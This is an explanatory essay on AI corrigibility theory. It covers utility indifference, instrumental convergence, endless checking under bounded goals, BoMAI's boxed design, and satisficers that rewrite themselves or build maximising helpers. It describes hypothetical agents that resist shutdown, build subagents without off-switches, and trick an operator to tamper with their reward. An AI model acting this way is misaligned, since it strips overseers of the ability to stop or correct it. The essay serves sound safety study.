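# Utility indifference and the problem of subagents built for a bounded goal

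## Background: maximisers, bounded goals and the agents they build

Utility indifference is a proposed safety technique for artificial agents. Designers write an agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not people switch it off, which gives it no reason to resist being switched off or to switch itself off. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the first proposal of this kind. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, it was also the first technical proposal for any part of the problem of getting AI systems to accept correction.

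Utility indifference has a known gap. An agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown may still build other agents, and the best-known formal version of the technique gives it no reason to make those agents stoppable too. There are arguments that even an agent asked for a handful of paperclips might build other agents, so the problem may not be limited to agents with ambitious goals. Following those arguments requires a little decision theory and a few terms.

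### Utility functions and maximisers

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The preferences can be of any kind, so the numbers need not measure pleasure or money. For an artificial agent, "prefers" and "wants" describe which outcomes its decision procedure selects and imply nothing about feelings.

Actions usually have uncertain outcomes, so the agent needs a way to score a gamble. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action:

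$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it has a utility of 0 if it rains and the walker gets soaked, and 10 if the day is dry and the walker has nothing to carry. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so a maximiser takes the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker would rank the outcomes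 the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

Adding the same constant to every outcome's utility does not change which action the agent prefers. In the original example, adding 100 to every outcome raises the scores to 105 and 104, so the agent still takes the umbrella. The probabilities of an action's outcomes sum to one, so adding $c$ to every outcome raises every action's expected utility by exactly $c$ and leaves their order unchanged. Multiplying every utility by a positive number also preserves the order. A utility of 5 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with other utilities.

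Adding a constant to only some outcomes, unlike adding it to all of them, can change which action scores highest, and utility indifference depends on this difference. Suppose the walker receives a bonus of 10 in every outcome where it rains. Taking the umbrella now scores 11 and leaving it scores 10. Both scores rise by 6 because neither action affects the weather, so the choice stays the same. Now suppose the walker can also take the umbrella and seed the clouds, which makes rain certain but lowers the score by 1. Without the bonus, this option scores 4, which is less than taking the umbrella alone. With the bonus, it scores 14, the highest of the three.

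Adding a constant to the agent's utility in one branch of the future therefore doesn't change what the agent does once it is in that branch, but it does change how hard the agent will work to reach or avoid it. If the branch begins with someone pressing an off-switch rather than with rain, the designer can use the constant to control how attractive shutdown looks to the agent in advance without changing how it behaves afterwards. Utility indifference is an attempt to set that constant exactly.

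The usual argument for expecting a powerful AI to be a maximiser is that anything else wastes resources by its own standards. Omohundro (2009), in his *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. He argued that a system able to inspect and improve itself would have reason to remove such flaws and would end up close to an ideal maximiser.

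That argument is weaker than it sounds. An agent may lose very little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them, as Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will*, and it saves the effort of removing them. A utility function also presupposes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. Some proposed safety designs rely on agents that don't compare every pair of outcomes. No real machine can search every possible action for the best one, so the maximiser is an idealisation, useful because its incentives are easy to work out.

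### Why different goals favour the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would show a common set of tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. On this view, a maximiser would have these drives even if its goal were harmless and gave no instructions about off-switches, money or other people.

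Omohundro's standard example, set out at length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so preventing that has high expected utility even though the function contains no term for survival. If somebody tries to make the robot value checkers too, it has reason to resist, because it would play less chess in future, which is bad by its current utility function. It also has reason to acquire money, which buys chess tuition, and extra computers, which allow deeper search. If theft is the easiest way to get them, it has reason to steal, because nothing in its utility function counts against theft.

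Bostrom generalised the observation into the instrumental convergence thesis: certain intermediate aims improve the odds of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The final goal can be as eccentric as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* argues that a paperclip maker, an agent that wants one button held down for as long as possible, and an agent working for a flourishing galactic civilisation would all benefit from moving matter and energy efficiently.

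Bostrom rightly disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want. A machine would have the same kind of reason for staying switched on.

He also attached conditions that later retellings often omit. An agent might rewrite its own goals to make a promise believable, or because storing part of its utility function would take more resources than that part could ever justify. A software agent that can copy itself freely may place little value on the survival of any particular copy, provided that something with the same goal continues to exist. An agent with poor technology or strong rivals may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort.

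*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) responds to several broader objections with a mathematical model. Among them are Mark Waser's view that cooperation is itself a convergent means, so intelligent systems will drift towards ethical behaviour, and Frank Tipler's view that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. The model divides a universe into regions and considers an agent that is indifferent to one of them, meaning that its utility function gives the same value to every state that region could be in. The agent can still benefit from using the region, because extra resources never reduce what it is able to do. If some course of action there returns at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them, the agent loses nothing by carrying it out, and it gains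 whenever the resources produced are useful elsewhere. Agents in the model do trade and cooperate, but only while that yields more than taking things by force or other means.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer the claim that an agent indifferent to humans would leave them in peace, but they do so in a simplified universe whose regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, which they concede is not entirely realistic. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's basic desires are picked at random. He found, among other things, a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards preserving one's desires. The second bias is weaker than a universal law, but it supports Bostrom's view that agents tend to preserve their goals, the tendency that causes most trouble for anyone hoping to correct a machine after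 switching it on.

### Subagents and successors

Building another agent is a useful way to pursue many goals. A subagent is a separate agent or autonomous process that an agent builds and that can act without it. Even a simple control program that keeps a production line running after the agent that wrote it is gone would count. A successor is an agent that replaces its maker, including a rewritten version of the maker itself.

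Omohundro saw subagents as insurance. A system can copy itself, or create proxy agents that promote the same utility function, and spread them out so that no single accident or attack destroys them all. He added that the original would usually still have reason to survive, since it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent whose goal is to save the world and which creates a sub-agent solely to make money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money.

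Both kinds of offspring make it harder to say what it means for a safeguard to last. Suppose programmers add a function to a paperclip-making search system that shuts it down when somebody presses a button. If the system understands its own code well enough, its search will find that deleting the function leads to more paperclips, and it will delete the function when it can. Arbital describes such code as reflectively inconsistent, because a reflectively consistent agent would not choose to change its own design.

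A safeguard must do more than keep an agent from modifying itself. An agent is reflectively stable if it leaves itself alone and also builds only subagents and successors that keep the same safety property. Omohundro considered and dismissed a suggestion that might meet only the first condition, which was to give a system a revulsion against altering its own code. He said such a system might build proxy agents to run the modified computations for it.

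For concreteness, picture a paperclip-making agent that has a shutdown function and this kind of revulsion. It never touches the function. It does need a program to run a second factory, so it writes one from scratch and leaves out the shutdown function, which would have taken extra time to write and test. When somebody presses the button, the first agent stops as designed and the second factory carries on. Every line of the original code is intact, and the agent was reflectively consistent throughout. It was never reflectively stable. (Arbital's statement of what an off-switch needs covers both requirements: the agent should approve of the shutdown function in its own code and preserve the behaviour in whatever it builds.)

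The word "tiling" has two meanings in writing about these agents, which causes some confusion. Tiling the universe means filling all reachable space and matter with copies of one thing, such as machines or agents, as in the familiar case of the paperclip maximiser that turns everything into paperclips. Bostrom describes how self-reproducing space probes could carry out this expansion, spreading outwards from the home planet in a growing sphere. In the theory of self-modifying agents, tiling is a property that designers want. An agent tiles if it approves of successors built like itself, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles. This is hard to achieve, partly because an agent has to trust a successor that may be much more intelligent than itself. An agent could tile in this second sense without ever expanding beyond its laboratory, but a machine that did set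 out to fill the universe would benefit greatly from a reliable way to produce helpers that kept to its goal.

### Stopping an agent, and teaching it

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues formalised the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), and also require that any subagents or successors the agent builds obey shutdown commands.

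Value learning is a design in which the agent starts out unsure of its utility function and learns it from evidence, usually about people. Arbital treats the off-switch as a very simple case of value learning, because a button press is a single piece of evidence that should change what the agent pursues without giving the agent a motive to tamper with the button.

Most of the examples above involve goals of which more is always better, such as winning chess games or making paperclips. An agent with such a goal can always use more resources, and it objects to being unplugged. The obvious remedy is to give it a bounded goal, which it can fully meet, such as making ten paperclips. That takes about a metre of wire and a few minutes' work. But Bostrom thought that even an agent with a target of 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without limit, if only to keep checking its count. This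 raises the questions of why an agent would do so much in pursuit of such a small goal, and whether people could stop it.

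## Why a bounded goal does not limit the resources an agent uses

An instruction to make ten paperclips specifies the number of paperclips but doesn't limit how much wire, electricity or machinery the agent may use to make sure there are ten. People call goals bounded in at least four senses, only one of which concerns resources.

### Four senses of "bounded"

A bounded utility function may have a maximum. If every outcome with at least ten paperclips has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, the agent can't score above 1. This limits how good an outcome can be by the agent's standards, but not how many resources the agent uses to reach it. The function may also have an upper limit that the agent can never reach. If $n$ paperclips have a utility of $1 - 1/2^n$, the score always stays below 1, but every extra paperclip raises it slightly, so the agent always has a reason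 to make more.

If the goal is a target number of paperclips, "at least ten" and "exactly ten" lead to different behaviour. Suppose each paperclip has a 1% chance of being defective. If the agent makes ten, the probability that all of them are sound is about 0.904. The probability of having at least ten sound ones rises to about 0.995 if it makes eleven and about 0.9998 if it makes twelve. Each further spare raises the probability again, so an agent with the goal "at least ten" has a reason to keep making paperclips. If the goal is "exactly ten", an eleventh sound paperclip spoils the result, so the agent has to rely on inspection instead of spares.

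A deadline limits the time at which the outcome counts, as in "ten paperclips in the tray at noon".

A limit on effort or resources restricts the means an agent uses to reach its goal. The designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for each unit of energy or computing time it uses, or cap the total.

Bostrom's argument about small goals concerns an agent that has a maximum and a target quantity, but no deadline and no cost.

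### The argument for endless checking

Bostrom used 32 paperclips as the goal in his 2012 paper and one million in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book he called the result infrastructure profusion, meaning that the agent turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, uses ten paperclips and lists this outcome among the "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and leave no chance to try again. The reasoning is the same whatever the number, and it depends on three premises.

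One premise is that the agent never becomes certain. After it has made the paperclips, it still gives some probability to having miscounted, or to having a false memory of making them. More evidence shrinks this doubt without removing it. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some finite number, so an agent that starts at odds of 99 to 1 never reaches the infinite odds that certainty would require. The same applies to tasks that involve no physical objects, since a machine that has calculated pi to ten decimal places can still give some probability to a fault in its circuits.

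Another premise is that further checking raises expected utility. When success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, the expected utility is simply the probability of success:

$$EU = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

The agent's utility function rewards paperclips in the tray and contains no term for confidence, so the agent does not value being sure for its own sake. A check is worth something only because it might uncover a mistake that the agent can still repair. Bostrom's agent takes corrective action where necessary, and this step matters a great deal for deadlines.

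The remaining premise, which Bostrom stated explicitly, is that further checking sacrifices nothing the agent values and that no alternative has higher expected utility. Each check adds much less expected utility than the one before, but an agent that cares only about paperclips has nothing better to do, so it will keep checking even for a one-in-a-billion chance of catching an error. Better checks need better instruments, more computers and factories to build them. The result is over-verification, in which the agent uses ever more resources to become surer that it has achieved a goal it has already achieved.

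Somebody might object that computers only carry out the steps in their programs, so a program that bends ten pieces of wire and halts will never check anything. That is true, but such a program is no maximiser, and the argument applies only to maximisers. (Satisficers, which accept any option that reaches a set threshold, are a different design with problems of their own.)

### What a recount is worth

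Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the tray ends up holding the right number of paperclips and 0 otherwise, and that the agent is 99% confident in its first count. Each recount has a 90% chance of catching any remaining error, which the agent then corrects, so each recount cuts the probability of an error by 90%. The last column shows the case where a designer has also subtracted 0.00005 units of utility for every recount.

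| Recount | Doubt afterwards | Gain in expected utility | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.00895 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.00085 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | −0.000041 |

The penalty makes the agent stop after three recounts. Without it, the agent would never stop, because the gains from recounting shrink but never reach zero. The designer doesn't need to choose the size of the penalty carefully, because even if it were a thousand times smaller, the agent would do only six recounts.

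So a small penalty is a powerful remedy if it actually applies to what the agent does. An agent with several goals is penalized automatically for some actions, since recounting takes time away from its other goals. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no other goals, so its designer has to add the penalty and decide which actions it covers. A penalty on each recount doesn't cover building a laboratory in which to recount. That gap matters once the agent starts to doubt the camera instead of the count, because looking through the same camera again won't resolve that doubt and the obvious next step is a better instrument.

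A penalty on the agent's own recounts also does not cover work done by others. Suppose the agent can write a program that recounts forever, and that writing it carries a penalty of 0.00005, the same as one recount. Three recounts by the agent itself gain 0.00999 with a penalty of 0.00015, leaving 0.00984. The program gains almost all of the 0.01 with a penalty of 0.00005, leaving 0.00995. The maximiser therefore writes the program and stops work, as the designer hoped, but its subagent keeps counting without penalty.

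Readers of the book ran into the same difficulty in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*. One commenter proposed a cap on the energy an AI may use and added that the total would "somehow" have to include all activity under its control. That requirement is most of the problem, because a designer can meter a machine's electricity but will find it much harder to define which events in the wider world count as the machine's doing. Another commenter suggested limits on computing cycles, energy and the area the AI may touch, together with a tolerance for being only 89 to 95% certain, but noted that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still expected it to be extremely difficult to constrain the AI.

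### Resources from places the agent does not care about

Bostrom's argument is informal. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares makes part of it exact, and also reveals which part depends on doubt. In their universe of separate regions, the agent takes an action in each region at every time step, using whatever resources it has assigned there. Eventually it halts everywhere, and its utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

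$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent pays nothing for time or effort, and it is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is constant.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action that returns at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels do. If an optimal strategy leaves room for a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes them. This remains true when the agent cares about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

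They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ bits, each 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero and the others contain at least $m$ zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. If that region has a positive weight instead, the agent still doesn't leave it alone, but sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

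The agent in the Bit Universe always has a use for another 1. Suppose instead that its goal is bounded. One region is a tray, the agent's utility is 1 if the tray ends up with ten paperclips, and people live in another region to which the agent is indifferent. If the agent can fill the tray using its own wire, resources from the human region can't increase its utility, so the theorem that it must use that region no longer applies. A weaker result still holds, that some optimal strategies use the region while others may not. The model doesn't determine which strategy the agent picks.

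The stronger conclusion holds again if the agent can be uncertain about whether it has succeeded. Every action in the model has a single certain result, so the agent always knows whether the tray is full. If utility is instead the probability of success, as in the recount example, an agent that is 99.999% sure can still gain up to 0.00001. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to use any region whose state matters to it by less than the amount it would gain. The bounded goal makes that gain tiny, but any gain is enough if the agent is wholly indifferent to the region. This is a short step beyond what Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove.

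Plentiful energy elsewhere gives little protection to the energy on Earth, since the agent can take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter holds roughly another hundred million joules per square metre. Showing that the agent would leave this energy alone requires showing that collecting it would use up more than it yields.

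They don't claim that real machines would find such strategies. Their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, so the model describes what a maximiser would have reason to do if it could work out how.

### Competing goals, deadlines and resistance

Giving an agent several goals does not necessarily reduce its total demand for resources. The usual explanation for why people don't spend their lives recounting paperclips is that they want other things, and an agent with several goals would also stop checking one of them when its effort was worth more elsewhere. But if it wants ten paperclips, a working stapler and a tidy desk, it has three things to verify, and extra computers and instruments help with all three. The agent has a reason to protect a forest or a city only if one of its goals gives value to the state of the forest or the city.

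A deadline limits checking more effectively. If the agent's utility depends only on what is in the tray at noon, then after noon a recount cannot lead to a useful repair, so checking is worthless even if the agent is still unsure of the count.

A preference for speed differs from a deadline. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind, develop technology or hoard resources on the way, since every detour would delay the delivery. This holds only until the milk arrives. The agent may then still assign a one-in-a-thousand chance to having left it at the wrong door, and the sooner it discovers such a mistake, the sooner the customer gets the milk. Because "as soon as possible" never expires, the agent can keep checking indefinitely after the delivery, which a goal of delivering the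 milk "within the next ten minutes" would not permit.

Even a true deadline does not fully limit what an agent does. A fast machine could do a great deal before noon, although *Superintelligence 12* notes that a short deadline favours direct work over long investments in infrastructure. An agent that doubts its own clock has a small reason to continue after noon. Anything the agent has started can also continue after the deadline. If it built a subagent at eleven o'clock to guard the tray, the subagent will keep guarding it unless somebody designed it to stop, and the agent had no reason to spend time before noon on that.

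A repeated target, such as ten paperclips every year, can give an agent a reason not to seize resources. If it seizes a power station to run its recounts, people may fight back, and if they win, it makes no paperclips next year. After three recounts it can gain at most 0.00001 on this year's batch, so the seizure is a bad bet if it carries even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all later batches. A one-off target gives much weaker protection, because an agent that has already made its paperclips may lose nothing if people switch it off while it tries to check them.

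This argument from prudence works best while the agent is weak enough to lose, and it weakens as the agent gets stronger or finds ways to act unnoticed. The repeated target also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off this year, because it needs to be running next year.

### How much the theorems prove

Philosophers have objected to the broader claim that machines with almost any goal will seek resources and power. Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflated, that resources would be useful to an agent and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become one because, for them, the drawbacks of trying outweigh the benefits. Gallow considers the reply that these drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, and answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply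 assumes something about the agent's desires.

With desires drawn at random, he also finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later, but none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. This seriously weakens the idea that almost any agent would hoard resources. It is less relevant to the paperclip agent, whose designer chose its goal deliberately and gave it no other.

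Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets a stricter requirement. He argues that supporting a prediction of catastrophe requires showing that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, not just that they would pursue some power. He applies this test to Benson-Tilsen and Soares and finds their results unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for humans will treat them badly, much as he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. For agents that do care about humans, the weight on the human region in the Bit Universe comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could make it large.

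The point about designers is a good one, but a large weight alone is no protection. The agent in the Bit Universe rearranges the regions it values, so the designers would also have to specify correctly what it values about them. Thorstad also suggests that designers might make the agent averse to risk, bound its utility function, or have it estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic and multiply the act's utility by that probability.

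Bostrom's argument starts from one item on that list, a bounded utility function. The bound doesn't stop the paperclip agent, whose utility never exceeds 1, but it makes the agent much easier to stop, because any other consideration worth more than the last 0.00001 of utility will outweigh another recount. Thorstad and Bostrom therefore disagree less than they appear to. Thorstad thinks it likely that designers will supply such a consideration or that an intelligent machine will have one, while Bostrom's argument describes an agent without one.

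Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) responds mainly to a different theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered every way of shuffling rewards among the states an agent can reach, and showed that most shuffles favour states that keep more options open. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

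Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour entering the network. Either that prediction is right and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to how it would treat shutdown. The objection damages arguments that count possible goals, but it doesn't apply to over-verification, which follows from one particular goal and the agent's doubt about whether it has met that goal.

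He also asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Would it give every living person tumours to speed up its research? The model refused, on the ground that this would cause unnecessary harm. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, but it is some evidence that language models don't behave like bare maximisers of the last instruction they received. (Researchers have since tested trained models on bounded targets directly.)

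### A time limit built into the agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents the most developed use of a time limit, a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward. A powerful agent of this kind would ordinarily have reason to seize control of the reward signal and neutralise anyone who might interfere. BoMAI's designers try to remove that reason by ensuring that any influence over the outside world comes too late to increase the agent's reward.

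BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions solely to maximise the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. BoMAI's text can therefore affect the outside world only after its rewards for that episode are settled, so gaining power there cannot increase them.

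During some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens less often as BoMAI learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, assuming the true description of its environment is among the hypotheses it considers from the start. Meeting this assumption would require simulating the entire world many times over, and they acknowledge that the algorithm is far from practical.

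BoMAI's designers also found a gap in their own reasoning. BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from, and its experience fits equally well with the reward being the number the operator typed or the number stored in a certain memory cell. An agent that believed the second hypothesis could try to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that would later tamper with the cell. The episode would be over by then, but the agent would still expect the tampering to increase its reward.

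Their solution is to make BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens within an episode. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so a heavy enough penalty on memory use should eventually eliminate the dangerous hypotheses. The safety proof formally assumes this difference in memory use, and the evidence for it is modest. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use grew with the size of the environment. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

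Even then, the guarantee is asymptotic. The probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so it guarantees nothing about any particular early episode.

If every assumption holds, BoMAI has no reason to build an outside agent for its own purposes, stoppable or not, because such an agent could not increase the current episode's reward. This is a stronger safeguard than a maximum, a target quantity or a simple deadline. But operators will want to use BoMAI's answers, and an answer can be a program. If an operator asks for software to run a factory, BoMAI has reason to write whatever program earns a high reward before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues accept that it will aim for convincing solutions, which are correct only as far as the operator can tell. If the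 operator doesn't check that the factory software has a working off-switch, BoMAI gains nothing by including one.

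## Agents that aim for enough instead of the most

The limits described so far restrict a maximiser's goal, time or resources, but the agent still takes the best action it can find within them. A designer could instead change the agent's decision rule so that it accepts any action that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites foraging animals as an example. Animals whose expected food intake falls short of what they need tend to prefer variable sources, while animals above that level tend to prefer reliable ones. An animal that only maximised its intake would have no reason to change its attitude to risk once its expected intake met its needs.

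Researchers have built learning algorithms on the same principle. The algorithms try neglected actions until one meets a set level of satisfaction, then keep using it. They usually choose from a fixed list of actions that doesn't include building another agent, but a system that can write and run its own programs has that option.

### Two agents that want nine paperclips

People use "satisficer" for two different designs. A threshold satisficer accepts any action that brings the expected number of paperclips to at least nine. A capped maximiser is an ordinary maximiser whose utility function counts paperclips up to nine and ignores the rest:

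$$\text{accept if } E[\text{paperclips}] \ge 9 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{maximise } E[\min(\text{paperclips}, 9)]$$

The two rules look almost the same but treat gambles very differently.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected value of min(paperclips, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 |
| Ten with probability 90%, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10^101 with probability 10^-100, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10^-100 |

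The threshold satisficer accepts all three. The capped maximiser takes the certain nine and regards the last option as practically worthless.

The middle row shows the advantage of the threshold design. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that meets its goal once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, so it has no reason to keep recounting them. A capped maximiser in the same position scores 8.1 and can still gain by checking, so the problem of over-verification returns. The last row, devised by a commenter on Armstrong's post, shows the drawback of the threshold design. An agent that judges options only by their average outcome will accept an almost certain failure if the unlikely prize is big enough.

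### Becoming a maximiser to reach the threshold

Armstrong argued that a threshold satisficer able to rewrite itself has a very easy way to succeed, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If $U$ is the utility function, then in general

$$E[U \mid \text{some agent maximises } U] \ge E[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U]$$

A maximiser with the same abilities can do anything the satisficer would have done, and it will do something else only if that has higher expected utility. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Armstrong made an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. When the plan is long and complicated and the rewrite is short, rewriting itself is easier. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers,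 unless somebody programs in exceedingly good criteria against this kind of rewrite.

The argument doesn't fully support the post's title. It shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, but the threshold rule doesn't make this preferable to any other acceptable action. "Easier" matters only if the agent's search tends to find simple plans first, which is plausible for many search procedures but is an extra assumption. A deeper problem is that the rule doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes. Bending some wire would meet the threshold, but so would launching a machine that fills the galaxy with umbrellas and then bending some wire.

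Another commenter, BruceyB, found a case where the satisficer needs the rewrite. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore

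$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$$

which is below nine. A maximiser would turn down the first prize and expect

$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9$$

Rewriting herself as a maximiser reaches the threshold and staying as she is does not, so she rewrites herself.

Sally's difficulty comes from choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy beforehand, she would choose "refuse the first prize" and leave her code alone. Armstrong accepted this but found it little comfort, since such a satisficer would in many situations already behave like a maximiser. He added that a satisficer with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. The example is also narrower than it first appears, because Sally needs only a rule for refusing one prize, and becoming a full maximiser is just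 one way to get it. If several strategies reach the threshold, her tie-breaking method still decides between them.

### Does the threshold belong inside the utility function?

One reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* objected that Armstrong had created the problem by describing the agent badly. A utility function is supposed to contain all of an agent's preferences, including its preference for stopping at nine. If the function keeps rising after nine and the threshold sits outside it, the agent will discard the threshold when it can. The reader compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. If the threshold is part of the utility function, the reader argued, the agent has no reason to become a maximiser.

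The incentive to self-rewrite does disappear on the game show. A capped maximiser values 9 and 10 paperclips equally, so its expected utility is 8.5 whichever prize it takes, and it gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong answered that an agent with this utility function is already a maximiser, whereas his kind of satisficer tends to become one. He thought the remaining dispute was about words, and the reader agreed.

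Armstrong was right about that, and it weakens the hope that satisficing will make an agent safe, wherever the designer puts the threshold. If the threshold stays outside the utility function, the agent has no stable reason to respect it. Moving it inside gives the agent the kind of bounded goal that Bostrom's argument about endless checking starts from.

### The helper that carries on

Tim Tyler, who had written about the problem in 2009, commented on the post that he thought the emphasis on self-modification was misplaced. He argued that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a maximising helper that gathers resources. When the satisficer reaches its threshold and stops, the helper may continue unsupervised unless somebody has taken care to prevent it.

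This version is harder to repair than Armstrong's. Forbidding a satisficer to change its own code would have stopped Sally from rewriting herself, but it doesn't stop a satisficer from writing a separate program. The satisficer's target can still be only nine paperclips. It starts the helper, calculates that the expected total is now above nine, and has nothing left to do. If people then switch the satisficer off, the helper keeps turning wire into paperclips, because the satisficer, like the agent that built a second factory, had no reason to give its helper a shutdown function.

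The helper needn't be a maximiser either. Another commenter suggested a paperclip-making von Neumann machine, which builds copies of itself. Such a machine could be far too simple to maximise anything and still be, in the commenter's words, "insanely dangerous". A rule against building maximisers wouldn't prohibit it. Armstrong conceded that coding a ban on unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky, and most of the difficulty is in defining "something similar".

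He had also tried to make an agent that keeps satisficing, by requiring that it never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. He found that it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because an agent that receives no new information never has to lower its estimate. The agent would then stop, but any helper it had already built would keep running.

### Turner's result on satisficers and power

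Armstrong's argument concerns what a satisficer may do, while Alexander Turner asked what satisficers would do across many goals. He extended his earlier theorem about shuffled rewards to agents that don't maximise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the formal version, which applies to any retargetable decision rule. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if swapping the utilities of two groups of outcomes moves the agent's choice with them. If one group contains several rearranged copies of another, the shuffles of the utilities that make the agent favour the larger group outnumber those that make it favour the smaller.

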